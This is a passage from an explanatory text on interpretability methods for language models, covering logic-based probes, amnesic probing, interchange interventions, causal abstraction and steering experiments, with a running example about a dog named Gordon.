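The study shows that this design can't separate reasoning from format. The model may still represent deduction. A better experiment would use one dataset with all three kinds of reasoning in the same format. The animal experiment has a similar flaw, because its φ9 sentences name the macroclass that the probe is meant to infer.

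### Structure that belongs to the added system

A logical component can also have a neat internal structure that the language model lacks. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system called LoGIST to make language models reason more consistently. It converts each problem into a decision diagram, a graph of true-or-false choices that is the same for all logically equivalent versions of the problem. It then uses a trained encoder to turn the diagram into a vector and feeds that vector into the language model.

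They examined what happens to this vector when a problem gains another reasoning step. If *h* is the vector for a set of rules, they calculated

δ = *h*(all steps up to *n*) − ( *h*(steps before *n*) + *h*(step *n* alone) )

δ is the part of the combined vector that adding the separate vectors doesn't explain. If the encoder combines steps in a regular way, δ should point in a similar direction for every problem. The score measures how closely each problem's δ matches the average direction for all the others, with 1 being a perfect match. The encoder averaged 0.910, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own hidden states averaged 0.363 on the same problems in English.

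The regular structure therefore came mainly from the encoder. If the researchers had examined only the encoder's vectors, they might have concluded that Llama combines steps in an orderly way. The result doesn't rule out such a structure somewhere in Llama, because they used only the last layer's hidden states, averaged over all tokens, which could hide a pattern in an earlier layer or a single token. The encoder also had an advantage because it started from the formal diagram. Studies that use a logic-based probe should look for the claimed structure in the frozen hidden states before any trained component transforms them.

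### A checklist for a logic-based probe

The order matters, because no later control can rescue sentences that give away the answer.

1. **State the claim and the reader.** Before training, write down which property the hidden states should make readable, at which tokens and layers, and to what kind of probe.
2. **Separate the label from the wording.** Name the breed without the macroclass, and include grammatical but false statements. Use the same format and source for every label.
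3. **Hold out whole classes and logical structures.** New sentences about familiar classes still allow the probe to use memorised labels.
4. **Start with a simple probe.** Use a fixed token and linear predicates, then add the attention layer and the small networks one at a time and record how much each raises the score.
5. **Measure what the text provides.** Train the same probe on layer 0, on counts of shared words and on inputs without the premises. Use conditional probing to find what the later layers add.
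6. **Run the artificial baselines.** Use shuffled labels, random features and an untrained copy of the model, and train a separate probe for each.
7. **Test for memorisation.** Give each class a fixed random macroclass and report the selectivity. This test needs classes that appear in both training and test sentences. Report the description length as well if the probe is large.
8. **Check the formulas.** Score implications only where the "if" part is true, to avoid vacuous satisfaction, and compare each conjunction with what its parts predict. If any predicate has no labels, check for reasoning shortcuts.
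9. **Record the model's own answer.** Measure its margin between "Yes" and "No" on the same cases, with a threshold fitted on other cases, and report how much the probe improves on it.

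## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

The controls in the previous section test whether a probe's score comes from the language model or from the probe. A probe can pass all of them and still read information that has no effect on what the model writes.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of information that a model contains but does not use. The example adds one neuron to a layer of a language model. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and nothing later in the model depends on it. A probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, but removing the neuron would not change the model's output.

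Nobody adds neurons like this to real models, but real hidden states also contain a lot of information that any one prediction doesn't need, such as Gordon's diet when the next word is "Munich".

An intervention directly tests whether the model uses what the probe reads. The researcher changes a hidden state while the frozen model runs, and the remaining layers continue from the changed vector. If the output changes, the change to the hidden state caused it.

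### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the frozen hidden states.
2. Remove the part of each hidden state that lies along the directions the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and remove its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the commonest label.
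5. Pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

Step 2 replaces each hidden state *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*, where *w* is a direction of length 1. If *h* is (3, 1) and *w* is (0.6, 0.8), then *w*·*h* is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6*w* leaves (1.44, −1.08). After this step, a probe that relies on *w* gets 0 from every hidden state.

One round of erasure is rarely enough to stop a linear probe from working. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 264 of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base's hidden states to stop linear probes from predicting broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Removing that many dimensions could harm the model whichever ones they were, so for comparison they separately removed 264 random directions. The table gives percentages for the last layer. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

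| Property erased | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Words correct after erasing | Words correct after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
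| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT relied on parts of speech. Erasing the broad part-of-speech categories reduced its accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 5. Probes could also read where phrases start, but erasing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasure reduced BERT's accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.09.

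Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations, such as subject and object, matter for predicting words. The control gives this less support, because removing 738 random directions leaves only 30 dimensions and does nearly as much damage as removing the chosen ones.

The result also depends on the task. In this test, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, which is why its accuracy started at 94%. When the researchers hid each word, accuracy started at about 57%, and erasing broad parts of speech reduced it to 33.3%. Erasing phrase starts lowered it by only 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions.

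Erasure can remove too much or too little. Erasing "carnivore" from the hidden states for "German Shepherd" would also remove part of anything that correlates with it, such as "mammal". Information that only a nonlinear probe can read might survive and still affect the output. Erasure also shows only what happens when information is missing, whereas a rule about habitats makes a more specific prediction about what the model should write if the animal were different.

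### Swapping states between two texts

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the frozen model on a *source* text and saves a hidden state, then runs the model on a *base* text and replaces the hidden state at the same place with the saved one. The rest of the base run continues as usual.

The researcher often swaps only one component of the hidden state. With *w* = (0.6, 0.8) again, suppose the base state is (3, 1) and the source state is (1, 5). Their components along *w* are 2.6 and 4.6. Adding 2 times *w* to the base state gives (4.2, 2.6), which matches the source along *w* and the base in the perpendicular direction.

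In causal abstraction, the researcher predicts the effect of each swap using a simple algorithm that the model might be following. The algorithm has a named variable for each intermediate result. For Gordon, it could work out his class, apply a rule that links classes to habitats, and output the habitat. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, running it on the base text but taking the value of "class" from the source text. If the model and the algorithm give the same output for every pair of texts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model.

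The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *f*(*bᵢ*; *h* ← *h*(*sᵢ*)) = *A*(*bᵢ*; *V* ← *V*(*sᵢ*)) ]

Here *f* is the language model, *A* is the algorithm, and *bᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the base and source of pair *i*. The arrows stand for the swaps of a hidden state *h* in the model and of the variable *V* in the algorithm. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

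A high IIA can come from swaps that do nothing. If the algorithm predicts a changed output for only 40 of 100 pairs, and the model answers every base text correctly, a swap with no effect has an IIA of 60%. For this reason, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) focuses on pairs where the swap changes the output.

The researcher also needs to know which component to swap. Distributed alignment search learns this by gradient descent. It rotates the hidden states so that a few coordinates carry the variable, swaps those coordinates, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the model's outputs match the algorithm's, while the model stays frozen. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a model and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not by itself show where the model represents each variable.

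### Turning Gordon into a trout

In one example, the base text is "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon lives in a" and the source text is "Gordon is a rainbow trout and Gordon lives in a". Both animals have two-word names, which helps to line up the tokens, and both texts end with "a" so that one word can give the answer. The rule is that German Shepherds live in houses and trout live in rivers.

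The simplest swap replaces the complete hidden states of "German Shepherd" with those of "rainbow trout". At layer 0 this is the same as editing the sentence, so the continuation should change from "house" to "river". Near the top of the model the swap should have little effect, because the final token's hidden state already contains the relevant information from the earlier tokens. The layers where the effect fades show roughly where that information moves to the final token.

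But a complete swap carries over everything the model represents about trout, including any direct association with rivers. Testing the rule requires swapping only the component that represents the class. The continuation should still change if the model works out the habitat from the class, but stay the same if it links the words "German Shepherd" directly to houses.

The coefficients of a linear class probe define directions, which are candidates for that component. The Logic Tensor Probe's small networks don't have one fixed direction for each class. Instead, one could compute the gradient one step further back than in training, to the hidden state, to find which change would make isOfClass(obj, trout) truer. The intervention would then test whether that change affects anything the model uses or only the probe's output.

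Zhang and McCoy's hypothesis about fillers and roles suggests another way. If each word is bound to its role, replacing one animal with another adds a predictable vector:

*W*( ( *f*(trout) − *f*(German Shepherd) ) ⊗ *r* )

where *r* is the vector for the animal's role in the sentence. In ModernBERT, a sentence-vector model, such predicted differences had an average cosine of 0.94 with the actual ones when only the subject of a sentence changed. Zhang and McCoy also report that interventions constructed from their hypothesis perform comparably to standard ones.

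The size of the effect matters as well as which word scores higher. Suppose the model's score for "river" minus its score for "house" is −3 for the base text and +4 for the source text. If the swap raises the base text's difference to +2, it has covered 5 of the 7 points between the two texts, or 71%.

The same swap should also change how the model completes prompts about the class, such as "Gordon is a kind of". The two answers together are more informative than either alone.

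| Class: "Gordon is a kind of" | Habitat: "Gordon lives in a" | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" becomes "fish" | "House" becomes "river" | The component affects both, as the rule predicts |
| "Dog" becomes "fish" | No change | The model uses the component for class, but gets the habitat some other way |
| No change | "House" becomes "river" | The component carries information about habitat, and the class probe was reading a correlate |
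| No change | No change | The model doesn't use this component here, or it has another copy elsewhere |
| Nonsense | Nonsense | The swap damaged the hidden state |

If the swap affected the class but not the habitat, that would be the most useful evidence against the rule, because it would show that the swap was strong enough to work and that the model uses the component for something. The model might still have computed the habitat at a layer below the swap, so the researcher should repeat the test at every layer. If the swap did not affect the habitat at any layer, a direct association between the breed and houses would be the better explanation.

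An effect on both wouldn't prove the rule, because the swapped component might contain class and habitat together. It would help to test more pairs, such as replacing the German Shepherd with a Persian cat, which should change the class but not the habitat. The invented animals from earlier would also help. If the text states that blickets live in rivers and wugs live in houses, swapping "blicket" for "wug" should change where Gordon lives.

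*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. A successful swap gives evidence for the other two, because it makes the hidden state wrong about Gordon and the model then writes text consistent with the error.

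### Random directions as a control

Any large enough change to a hidden state can alter the output, so the researcher should add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and token, and compare their effects with the swap's. Suppose that random vectors move the score difference by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An effect of 5 points would be almost ten standard deviations above that average, but an effect of 1 point would be only 1.6. In Sahoo and colleagues' steering test, a quarter of the random vectors did at least as well as the chosen one.

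Random vectors are still a fairly weak control, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any particular direction the model uses. A swap that beats this control shows that its direction matters, but not that the direction represents class. A harder comparison would be to swap the component that encodes an irrelevant property, such as Gordon's name.

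### Swaps in experiments on categories and entailment

The closest published experiment to the trout design comes from Rodriguez and colleagues. They gave four models, each with 2 to 9 billion weights, questions such as whether, given that birds are "daxable", robins are too. Their algorithm has a variable for whether the second noun is a kind of the first. They used distributed alignment search on 3,000 of these questions to find a component for that variable, then swapped it between other questions. Swapping in the component from a question about unrelated nouns should turn "Yes" into "No".

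With a similarity measure based on human judgements, IIA was between 0.80 and 0.85 at the best location in each model. The effect was strongest around the last token of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral-7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma-2-9B. Swaps at the first noun had little effect.

They then tested the same components on questions where membership and similarity conflict, such as those about a bird that isn't much like other birds, or an animal that resembles a bird but isn't one. IIA fell to between 0.63 and 0.67, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations mix membership with similarity. Some of the drop may come from the models' own errors. The algorithm always answers correctly, but the models got 15% to 21% of the questions wrong even without a swap, often because of similarity. Either way, a successful trout swap could partly reflect how little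 a trout resembles a dog.

Distributed alignment search could also have learned to produce the right answers by itself. To check, the researchers replaced "Yes" and "No" with the unrelated words "chart" and "view". IIA was always lower with these words, so the original result depended on something the models already did.

An earlier paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), applied swaps to a rule closer to formal logic. If a man owns a poodle, he owns a dog, but "not" reverses this, so if he doesn't own a dog, he doesn't own a poodle. The paper tests BERT against an algorithm that works out how the two nouns are related, then reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not". The most promising of 36 locations was layer 3, at the noun in the second sentence. Swaps there had the effects the algorithm predicts within four groups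 of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. A search selected those groups because they fit the algorithm, so they show that BERT sometimes behaves like it, but not how often.

A circuit study divides the model more finely, changing the output of individual attention heads and feedforward steps and tracing which later components depend on each one. For Gordon, it would look for heads that carry his class from "Shepherd" to the final token and a later step that turns that class into a habitat. Researchers have traced a circuit of this kind in GPT-2 small for a simpler task, choosing the right name to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The BERT study found one logical variable at one location but did not trace a derivation from component to component.

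### Readable early, but hard to steer

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading with steering over the course of training. Xun used six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released copies saved during training. The models had from 160 million to 12 billion weights, and Xun tested them at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000 on four families of simple tasks.

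By step 1,000, linear probes could read the correct answer from every model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. The models' own output scores took much longer to improve. The AUROC of the 12B model's scores started close to chance, at 0.524, and rose to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last saved copy. The AUROC of the 2.8B model's scores rose from 0.534 to 0.968.

Xun then added a vector along the probe's direction to the hidden state and compared the change in the correct answer's score with the change from random vectors of the same length. The result was within two standard deviations of the random average in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four others, all in the first 2,000 steps, adding the vector made the correct answer less likely. It made the correct answer more likely only in the 12B model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000.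 About two of the 48 results would fall outside the range by chance.

In most of these models, the probe's direction never developed a clear effect, although the paper's subtitle describes representations as becoming readable before they become causal. Xun preregistered two hypotheses about how the timing depends on model size and training, and the results for both were indeterminate.

By the end of training, the 2.8B model's output reflected the answer, so the model must have been using some information about it. But steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect, which suggests that the probe was reading a different direction from the one the model used. Alternatively, the interventions may have been too weak. Xun found no effect at other strengths, but the largest effect of the standard vector anywhere was 0.016 points, less than the noise level Xun reports for the two largest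 models.

The probes' early success may also mean little, because the experiment didn't include untrained copies of the model. If the answer was easy to recognise from the text, a probe might have done just as well at step 0.

Two other papers on Pythia help explain the delay. A model's readout is the final step, which turns hidden states into scores for words. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that hidden states in the 1B and 6.9B models encode whether a subject is singular or plural before the readout expresses it. In small training runs, raising only the readout's learning rate made the models express this information sooner. Some information is therefore present before the readout has learned to use it.

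However, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that binding, which Feng and colleagues used to match names with countries, became easier to read only gradually over training in the 1.4B model. In the 160M and 410M models, the probes ended no better than chance. A sentence about Gordon and two kinds of invented animal depends on binding, so Xun's near-perfect early scores may not carry over to it.

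### When the mapping is too flexible

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, which assumes that each variable lies along certain directions. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, however complicated, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

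1. The possible inputs are countable, as all texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that the swapped parts of the hidden states can identify the base and source texts. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then compute the algorithm's answer for that pair. By the third condition, some hidden state makes the network output that answer, and the mapping can produce that state even if the network wasn't following the algorithm.

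The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so the researchers also tried to train some. For the task about Juana and Kristi, they used an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible neural network as the mapping, they reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million random weights. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the fifth condition, and the mapping must have learned the task itself.

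The 410M model started to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping had an almost perfect IIA from the beginning of training. A linear mapping came close to that only once the model was fully trained, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

Interventions that need a trained mapping have the same problem as flexible probes, though interventions were meant to avoid the weaknesses of probing. A large mapping can learn to produce the right output after a swap, just as a large probe can learn the labels by itself. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about ideal probes rests on the same assumption as the second condition, and Tiago Pimentel is an author of both papers.

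One of the two main replies is to allow only linear mappings, because they can do less of the computation themselves. This assumes that models store information linearly, but some small networks store it nonlinearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody had found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model as of 2025.

In its main reply, that paper accepts the theorem but argues that a good explanation must also predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces either both match or both differ. The explanation that the child compares each pair and then compares the results predicts that the child will also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. A mapping fitted to particular inputs makes no such prediction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found evidence for this in their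 own experiments, where a flexible mapping trained on one set of names failed on sentences with other names.

Testing on new cases is therefore a practical safeguard, and the trout design can do this by training the mapping on some animals and testing it on others. Such testing doesn't settle which mappings are acceptable, because a mapping could generalise well to new animals and still do part of the reasoning itself.

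Linear mappings aren't completely safe either. The "parasite features" in Sutter, Yao and colleagues' title arise when a mapping joins two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that affects the output. They proved that an invertible linear mapping can do this if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart, and that a rotation can under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, they trained a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation to make the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural, though English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

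They found a more plausible-looking case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. An earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that such models might have a variable for carrying the one. For 27 + 64, removing the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, and they used their mapping to find a two-dimensional component that could make such changes. But the model hardly relied on this component to add, since erasing it lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing random components of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a margin of 0.13.

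The same could happen with Gordon. One direction might separate dogs from fish and another might make "river" more likely, and a trained swap could connect them even if the model never does. So after a successful swap, the researcher should erase the same component and check whether the model still gives the right habitats for ordinary dogs and fish. If it does, the swap probably created the link between class and habitat, although a model can sometimes compensate for an erased component.
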